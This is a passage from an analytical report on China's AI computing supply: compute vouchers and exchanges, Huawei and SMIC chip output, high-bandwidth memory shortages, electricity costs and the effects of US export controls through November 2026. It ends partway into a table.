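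Regional results vary a lot. In Sichuan, China Mobile connected more than 540 PFLOPS to the local platform and listed over 20 products, and CAICT reports just over ten customers ordering online. Shenzhen's platform had connected more than 130 pools of machines around the country, with over 17,000 PFLOPS for AI. A start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used the platform to train its model on machines in Guizhou. The exchanges are meant for this kind of use, though this is only one example.

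Most customers probably still buy directly from a cloud company. CAICT estimates that AI computing services were worth more than 130 billion yuan in China in 2025, and lists Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent as the leaders. Each of these companies already does what an exchange does across its own data centres, and gives customers one bill and one support team.

### What are officials changing?

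The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that vouchers help with small, specialised models but can't support the training of leading ones. The largest voucher in Beijing's city scheme, which covers half the bill up to 30 million yuan, would rent about 430 H100s for a year at SemiAnalysis's price, whereas Meta used more than 16,000 for Llama 3. Limits in other cities are also large for a start-up but small for a leading lab. Shenzhen has raised its limit from 3 million yuan in 2024 to 10 million, and Shanghai now offers up to 40 million for industrial AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization.

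Officials have done more about the slow payments. E-Town's new platform removes the wait for model vouchers, and the zone has promised to speed up compute vouchers too. Beijing is testing a system for open-source projects in which cloud companies and other platforms supply the usage records and the developer doesn't have to apply.

Vouchers are also open to fraud. A data centre could rent chips to a sister company, collect the subsidy and report higher utilisation without the chips doing any useful work. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all exclude deals between related firms. Jiangxi's rules, in force since August 2026, let the province recover money from cheats and bar them from further vouchers, according to the Jiangxi Provincial Development and Reform Commission (2026).

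To improve the exchanges, the ministry's interconnection plan calls for common codes, standards and rules by the end of 2026. These should make machines easier to find and compare, but they won't make software written for Nvidia chips run on Huawei ones. Fibre is another limit. Xinwen Lianbo, a state television news programme, reported in June 2026 that the cables between east and west were struggling to keep up with the growth in computing, and that new ones would carry 16 times as much data as the previous generation.

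Some in the industry doubt that a public platform should match computing jobs to machines at all. Fang Lei, chairman of DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that customers should decide how to combine different suppliers, because they care most about the cost. In his view, the state should provide the network and leave the trading to competing firms. Tong of Tencent called the matching a very complex problem and said the answer was for companies to make better use of the chips they have.

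How long the vouchers last may depend on their cost. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects poorer inland cities to face pressure to cut vouchers that bring no quick economic return. Jiangxi now requires regular reviews of what its vouchers achieve. A useful review would compare firms that received vouchers with similar firms that did not, because a count of subsidised hours includes computing that companies would have paid for anyway.

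## Can China make enough AI chips, and can cheap power offset weaker ones?

China will probably not make enough AI chips to meet its own demand for at least the next two years, and cheap power does little to change that. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make AI chips equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, according to Epoch AI, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The tightest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Electricity is plentiful, so China can run inefficient chips once it has them.

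Vouchers and exchanges only distribute existing chips. To reach the ministry's target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, China must add about 1.7 million H100e a year. Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of the AI compute made by Chinese companies to Huawei, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100e in 2026. The rest must come from imports, smuggling or a large increase in output.

### How does a design become a working chip?

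Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Alibaba's T-Head design AI chips that other companies manufacture. US rules do not stop Chinese engineers from designing a powerful chip, but the factory has to be able to make it. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies because they are easier to make in China. The Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly made many of the older dies, while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to make most of the new ones.

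SMIC makes chips with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC prints the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have advanced machines of its own until after 2030.

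Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. Huawei would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the 950's smaller dies, but the chip would be slower.

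The 70 percent is only an assumption, but it allows a rough estimate of Huawei's wafer needs. A standard 300-millimetre wafer would provide about 50 working dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of these chips in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month. SMIC can process the equivalent of almost 500,000 such wafers a month, based on figures in the Economic Observer's report on Chinese chip factories, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), but only its most advanced lines can make AI chips.

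High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to get. Manufacturers stack layers of ordinary memory (DRAM) and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers is added successfully 96 percent of the time, 72 percent of stacks work, but at 85 percent, only 27 percent do.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix in South Korea. CXMT sent engineering samples to T-Head and Cambricon in October.

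The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. The estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year depends heavily on that stockpile and on slower memory:

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM and could come from CXMT | 750,000 |
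| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, so the actual share could be quite different. Huawei also works around the shortage by dividing inference between two chips. The 950PR handles the first stage, when a model processes the user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory speed. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

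Huawei designs the memory for its 950 chips but has given few details of how it makes them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). According to Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet, and Huawei has not named its source. Huawei's own HBM is weak evidence that the HBM shortage is ending, because a new design doesn't add factory capacity.

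The next step is packaging, which joins the dies and the memory into one device. The Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have long experience with it. US controls cover some of the tools that make vertical connections through silicon, but most of the machines that bond layers together remain available. The Economic Observer reported that JCET has raised its planned investment for 2026 from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly for advanced packaging.

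Software also determines how much of a chip's peak speed its users get. Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei now has 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Training on Chinese chips is possible, since Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was already training its next model on T-Head chips.

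### Why can't money fix every shortage?

| Step | Main Chinese suppliers | US limit | Position in 2026 | How soon more money helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head | Licences or prior classification to make advanced chips abroad | New Huawei chips every year | One to two years |
| Wafers and yield | SMIC | Advanced lithography machines | Factories 97 percent full | About two years for new lines, after 2030 for better machines |
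| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Foreign HBM and some tools | Enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | Several years |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Some tools | Expanding quickly | About a year |
| Software | Huawei and its users | None on writing it | Well behind Nvidia | Years, depending on how many people use it |

The times in the last column are rough judgements, but the spending figures support them. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because equipment arrived late. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that popular machines take 16 to 24 months to deliver and scarce ones longer. Giving SMIC more money would do little until the machines arrive.

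CXMT isn't short of money either. Its third-quarter revenue rose 613 percent from a year earlier to 118.7 billion yuan (about $18 billion), according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Wang (2026) argues in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the profits will help the company expand into HBM. But the shortage also makes ordinary memory very profitable, so CXMT gives up valuable sales whenever it uses a wafer for HBM instead, and most of its HBM3E stacks still fail.

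Improving yield takes time because engineers have to make stacks, find the faults and try again. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. A finished AI chip comes about five months after the HBM wafer.

The shortage could ease quite suddenly after that. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, in an optimistic case where several Chinese memory makers expand at once. That is more than the ministry's target for all of China's AI compute in 2030, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

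### Which forecasts of Huawei's output have held up?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei made about 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025. He projected that this figure would fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. All three numbers come from his high case, which he considered very aggressive.

| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Compute as a share of Nvidia's |
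|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5 percent, then 4, then 2 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | No total for all memory sources | Under 4 percent in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Not modelled | About 240,000 | Rising with CXMT's output | About 1 percent or less through 2028 |

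The share falls even as Huawei's output grows because Nvidia's grows faster. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 50 percent more chips each year, reaching 10.1 million in 2027, and that each new generation would be much more powerful.

The research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Tencent Technology. McGuire's high forecast for that year nearly matched the count, while his middle forecast was too low by half. The US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 for all Chinese AI chips was even further off. Forecasters may have underestimated how long Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory would last. If so, the 2025 total is weak evidence of how many chips China can make from its own parts.

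Huawei shipped 572,000 more AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. It is on course to exceed McGuire's middle case for the year but will probably miss his high case. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, it would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. That is possible, since Huawei planned to sell most of its 950DTs late in the year. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that, based on orders already received, the company expects AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026.

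TrendForce, another research firm, has a much higher forecast for the whole market. It expects shipments of 5 million high-end AI chips in China in 2026, up 83 percent. That implies about 2.7 million in 2025, while IDC counted 4 million AI chips of all kinds. The two firms evidently count different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Does Huawei's new roadmap change the forecasts?

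In September 2025 Huawei announced three new series of Ascend chips over three years. A year later it brought forward the release of the next series. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. McGuire had assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027, so the earlier release of a chip twice as fast might seem to double his 2 percent figure.

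Huawei's new 960DT chip probably won't increase the total computing power the company can produce, because each one needs twice as much memory as a 950DT. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the full version of the 950DT has 144. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both on the same process, so the faster 960DT probably needs about twice the silicon too. Huawei could use the same supplies to make one 960DT or two 950DTs, with about the same total speed.

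The earlier date narrows the gap between individual chips. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, but by its figures Rubin is only about nine times as fast as the 960. Faster chips also need fewer connections to reach the same total speed, which makes large systems easier to build.

But Huawei has reduced the size of those systems. Its 960 supernode, a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task, will have 4,096 chips and run at up to 8 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The earlier plan was for 15,488 chips. Experts quoted by the Taiwanese news site SETN see the cut as a sign that production capacity and HBM are short. It could also reflect the difficulty of building and running the larger system.

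Huawei's prices and statements are better evidence of a shortage. The Straits Times reported that the company raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said Huawei could not meet demand even within China, according to SETN. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) also describes the company as admitting that supply can't keep up. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

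Reports disagree about how many of Huawei's new 950 chips are already in use. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. TechNode says they contain the older 910C, while Wallstreetcn says they contain the 950. TechNode's version is more plausible, because a thousand of the 1,024-chip 950 systems that Huawei exhibited in July would hold over a million chips, nearly all the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A thousand of the older systems, at 384 chips each, would hold about 384,000.

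Other Chinese chipmakers reported rapid growth in the third quarter. Zhang gives revenue of 1.5 billion yuan for MetaX, up 367 percent from a year earlier, and 1.55 billion for Moore Threads, up 1,774 percent. Both started from low bases, and their combined revenue, about $450 million, is well under a fifth of what Huawei expects from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026. SMIC's revenue grew only 6 percent from the previous quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. These results are good evidence of strong demand, but SMIC's growth is a better guide to how fast supply can rise because its factories are nearly full.

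### How does the state create demand and supply?

Beijing creates demand for domestic chips partly by requiring public projects to buy them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The draft 2 trillion yuan plan would extend this approach with an 80 percent quota for domestic technology.

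Subsidies make the switch cheaper. The Financial Times reported in the same month that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These discounts mainly help buyers cover the extra cost of less efficient chips.

Chinese suppliers' share of the market is growing. TrendForce expects them to take 56 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 percent (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Chips that internet companies design for themselves would take another 23 percent and foreign suppliers 21 percent. But IDC put Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments at 34 percent in the first half, so the foreign share may be falling more slowly than TrendForce expects. US export controls have also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell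 how much Beijing's rules contributed.

A purchasing rule can't increase supply while Chinese chips are already scarce. If a state data centre has to buy Ascends, it competes for them with DeepSeek and ByteDance, and could then have few customers to use them. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, says limited chip production is an obstacle to the 80 percent goal. If that goal applied to all the compute China needs to add each year, it would require about 1.4 million H100e, more than the 1.1 million that Chinese companies will make in 2026.

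The rules could matter more in the long run. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can justify a new production line, and engineers who have to use Chinese chips will find and fix the chips' software problems. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive.

The state invests in chipmaking through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan for the whole chip industry. A single memory-chip maker, CXMT, now earns about a third of that in revenue every quarter. The fund can still pay for projects that private investors would find too slow or risky, such as Chinese lithography machines, but those projects take the longest to produce results.

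### What happened when foreign factories became harder to use?

On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that made it harder for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. Until then, a foreign factory could make a Chinese commercial chip on an advanced process (16 nanometres or below) if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule removed that option, so Chinese designers now need the United States either to classify the chip as uncontrolled beforehand or to grant a licence for each case.

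The Economic Observer cited market reports that TSMC had suspended affected orders from mainland customers without a licence. TSMC had not answered the newspaper's questions by publication. Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20 percent on the day the rule took effect, and Biren's fell almost 25 percent six days later. Designers with existing classifications said production was continuing normally.

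Some customers began preparing versions of their chips for mainland factories, which had little spare capacity. SMIC was using 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter. Hua Hong, which mostly makes less advanced chips, was running at 102.9 percent of its rated capacity, and its chairman thought it had to leave at least half of its orders unfilled. An analyst told the Economic Observer that factories had already allocated nearly all advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half.

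Moving a chip's production to another factory also takes months. Each factory has its own design rules, so engineers have to change the layout, make a new set of masks (the templates for printing circuits), produce a trial batch and get customers to test it. MetaX has largely arranged domestic production for its C600 series, so it is better placed than companies that waited and now have to join the queue.

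The returning orders could reduce China's output of AI chips for a while, because the rule also affects chips for phones, cars and fast optical links, which now compete for the same advanced lines. SMIC had already slowed its engineering and research work in the third quarter to finish urgent orders for chips that support AI systems. That produces more chips now but leaves engineers fewer test wafers for improving later ones.

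More orders won't increase the supply of HBM either. Lin Meibing, the analyst who described the allocation of capacity, considers HBM a tighter bottleneck than advanced wafers and says foreign makers have sold almost all their 2027 supply of HBM3E. Because the US rule also restricts renting compute abroad, Chinese companies will probably want more domestic chips just when supply is tightest. Alibaba's chief executive expects 2027 and 2028 to be the worst years of the shortage.

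### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 much faster chips. The Huawei system is faster overall at 16-bit precision but uses about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware. The table uses a typical figure of 140 kilowatts for the Nvidia system's power and Epoch AI's estimates for the 910C's speed.

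| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Total 16-bit speed | About 300 PFLOPS | About 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.3 times |
| Power | About 560 kW | About 140 kW | 4 times |
| Power per PFLOPS | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.4 times |

Peak speed probably overstates Huawei's performance. Semiconductor Engineering says that CloudMatrix uses four times the power for the same throughput, which would mean that its higher peak speed doesn't let it do more work. Nvidia's lead is also larger at the lower precisions that developers increasingly use for inference.

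The Huawei system uses 420 kilowatts more than the Nvidia one. Running both all year at Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the difference is:

420 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.35 yuan ≈ 1.3 million yuan

The extra electricity costs about $190,000 a year before cooling, only about 5 percent of what the 384 chips would cost. Huawei's revenue and shipments in 2025 imply an average price of about $9,200 per AI chip, or around $3.5 million for all 384.

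A newer Nvidia system would not change the result much. Nvidia says Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation in the GB200. But the Huawei system's electricity bill is only about 1.7 million yuan (around $250,000) a year, so even a rival that used no power could save its owner no more than that. At Chinese electricity prices, a buyer who can't get Nvidia chips has little reason to refuse Huawei's because of their power use.

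Electricity supply is not a serious obstacle either. If each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips from 2026 drew as much power as those in CloudMatrix, together they would need about 2.2 gigawatts. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. Even at a fifth of its maximum, the new capacity would supply about 86 gigawatts, almost 40 times what the chips would need.

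China's advantage in connecting new sites is harder to measure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from grid request to completion, but a comparable Chinese average is hard to find. Beijing's joint planning of power and data centres should shorten the wait in China, despite the problems the NDRC admits.

Slow grid connections could delay American data centres, which would help China somewhat. At the GB200's efficiency, the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would need about 18 gigawatts, eight times as much as Huawei's whole output would need. But about 96 percent of Nvidia's chips would have to sit without power before Huawei's could match the rest in computing capacity.

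## How quickly have Chinese labs scaled under US export controls?

Chinese labs could buy substitutes for the banned chips within about five months of each of the first two US chip bans, but since 2025 they have waited much longer. Their best models trail American ones by only about seven months, though they have far less computing power. Five US labs were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than twice what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies could access at home and abroad.

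Chinese factories can't close that gap soon, so the labs' growth has depended heavily on which foreign chips they could still buy or rent.

### How long did each substitute take?

The United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule barred chips that were very fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by reducing only one of those speeds. It offered Chinese customers the A800 within about a month and the H800 in March 2023. Both calculated as fast as the chips they replaced, but the A800's links carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800's carried 400 instead of 900.

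Slow links mostly hurt training. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, the company's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication, or about 15 percent. They would have needed some of those units for communication on an unrestricted H100 too, so the 2022 rule probably reduced DeepSeek's usable computing power by less than 15 percent, though working around it also took a good deal of engineering.

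A year later Washington closed the gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2023), brought a new rule into force on 17 November 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and scored chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation:

H800: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

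H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Under the US rule, chips that scored 4,800 or more on its performance measure needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, and some chips needed one at scores as low as 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under the lower limit and was taking orders by early 2024, about four months after Washington announced the rule. A lab needed nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H800. At a reported price of around $12,000 each, they cost about $80,000 in total, perhaps three times the usual price of an H100. The H20's disadvantage was far smaller for inference because it has fast memory.

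In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Washington reversed the decision in July, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and its sales never recovered. Legal Nvidia chips did not reach China in quantity again until the second half of 2026.

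Huawei's 910C was already on sale in April 2025 and has about five times the H20's peak 16-bit speed, but it was not an easy replacement. The H20 reads its memory faster and runs the Nvidia software that most labs use. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips shows how much the software matters.

| Control | Main substitute | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800, then H800 | One month, then five | Links a third to a half slower |
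| October 2023 | H20 | About four months | Nearly seven chips to match one H800 |
| April 2025 | Huawei 910C, later Nvidia's H200 | None on paper for the 910C, at least 15 months for the H200 | Adapting software, and too few chips |
| November 2026 (rented chips) | Probably data centres in China | Not yet known | Up to 11 months of Chinese chip output |

These delays are counted only until another chip went on sale, and a lab could wait much longer to get enough of them. The bans were also slow to affect the models that labs released, because companies had stockpiled chips. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, 14 months after the United States barred sales of the chip to China. The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, also trained on H800s, 21 months after the ban. The success of Chinese models in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the 2023 ban had failed, since most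 of its effect on training may not have arrived yet.

### Why did H200s pile up in Hong Kong?

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 and faster memory. On 15 January, BIS (2026) changed its policy to review export applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits.

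The conditions required sellers to send every shipment through an independent US testing lab and buyers to screen their customers. BIS also wanted a list of remote users in China and several other countries. The arrangement added a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

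Washington approved ten buyers of Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in mid-July as negligible. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. At perhaps $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s. This estimate is consistent with another figure from Reuters, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

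By early November, Beijing was the main obstacle to importing H200s. Reuters reported that around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the chips as sold, or the number may be too high.

If it is right, Beijing was keeping out more than half as much compute as all Chinese chipmakers will produce in 2026. At SemiAnalysis's H100 rental price of $2.35 an hour, the rent lost on the idle chips would be about $34 million a day. The policy is meant to reduce dependence on US technology, but Huawei already can't meet demand, so blocking H200s does little for its sales this year. Any benefit would come later, as with the rules that make public projects buy Chinese chips. In the meantime, the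 policy is a clear case of state direction leaving AI capacity unused.

The supply from Nvidia has since stopped too. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and planned no more shipments. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before over his relationship with a Chinese executive whom US officials suspected of spying. He had returned as chief executive by 4 December, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect US policy to go back to what it was.

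### What does the November 2026 rule change?

The newest control covers chips that never enter China. BIS (2026) released it in mid-November and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced US chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The limit is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. In H100s, that comes to:

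12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips score higher, so the limit allows fewer of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when a data centre switches to serving Chinese customers after its chips have arrived.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the limit of 760. At the limit, the same run would have taken about five months instead of two. A lab could still fine-tune models or run smaller experiments with that many chips, but it could not train a leading model in a reasonable time.

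Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which US officials consider likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. This exemption could help ByteDance, because TikTok relies on recommendations, but it would not cover training a chatbot. The rest of the rule tightens the checks on foreign chip factories. Those checks disrupted Chinese designers in November.

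| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres above the limit need a licence to keep serving Chinese customers |

Data centres that ignore the February deadline risk losing access to future US chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about earlier rentals are open to legal challenge, but few operators that depend on Nvidia can risk bringing one.

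Sellers of Nvidia chips acted before February. Within a week, they were refusing to supply cloud companies that planned to rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had refused only customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Thousands of B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, came up for resale, and B300 rents fell about 7 percent in a month. The lower rents suggest that other customers will get some of the compute China loses. Cloud business worth $12.58 billion has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis's research.

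Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba warned that the rule could hurt its plans for data centres abroad. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated that rented foreign chips could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

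Replacing all the chips ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 11 months of China's chip output at the 2026 rate. The actual loss should be smaller, because some rentals are below the limit, some are exempt and some may get licences. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that labs may train in China and run finished models abroad. This is plausible because inference is easier to spread over small sites.

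The rule will also test how useful China's idle data centres are. If they can handle the computing work that returns to China, rents for older Huawei chips should rise after February. If rents stay near July's 2.34 yuan an hour while labs complain of shortages, the idle chips are probably poor substitutes for the ones labs rented abroad.

Congress may tighten export controls further. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips and reviewing licences for sales to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures.

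### Where did the growth come from?

By ChinaTalk's count, about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 came from foreign-brand chips, and the companies obtained most of it without state direction.

| Source | Contribution | Who drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | H800s still trained leading models in 2025 | Companies that bought before the bans |
| Legal imports, including stockpiles | About a sixth of accessible compute | Companies, within limits set by both governments |
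| Smuggling | About a sixth | Private traders and buyers, as far as is known |
| Chips rented abroad | Over a third | Large private companies, above all ByteDance |
| Chinese chips | About a third | Huawei and other firms, with state funds and purchasing rules |
| More efficient training | Fewer chip-hours per model | The labs |

Smuggling seems to have grown in 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026. Part of any such gap is legitimate, because China records where goods were made and exporting countries record where they sent them. Prices are better evidence, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia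 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. This trade is now at risk, since Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

Efficient training also saved a great deal of compute. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. The saving came largely from a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters.

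This efficiency advantage is hard to keep. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them on many more chips. An efficient method helps a lab with few chips catch up with last year's models, but a rival with 20 times as many chips can use the same method to go further.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

The labs' own reports make it possible to estimate how much compute their models needed, using six calculations per active parameter per token.

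| Model | Release | Disclosed hardware | Active parameters | Training tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
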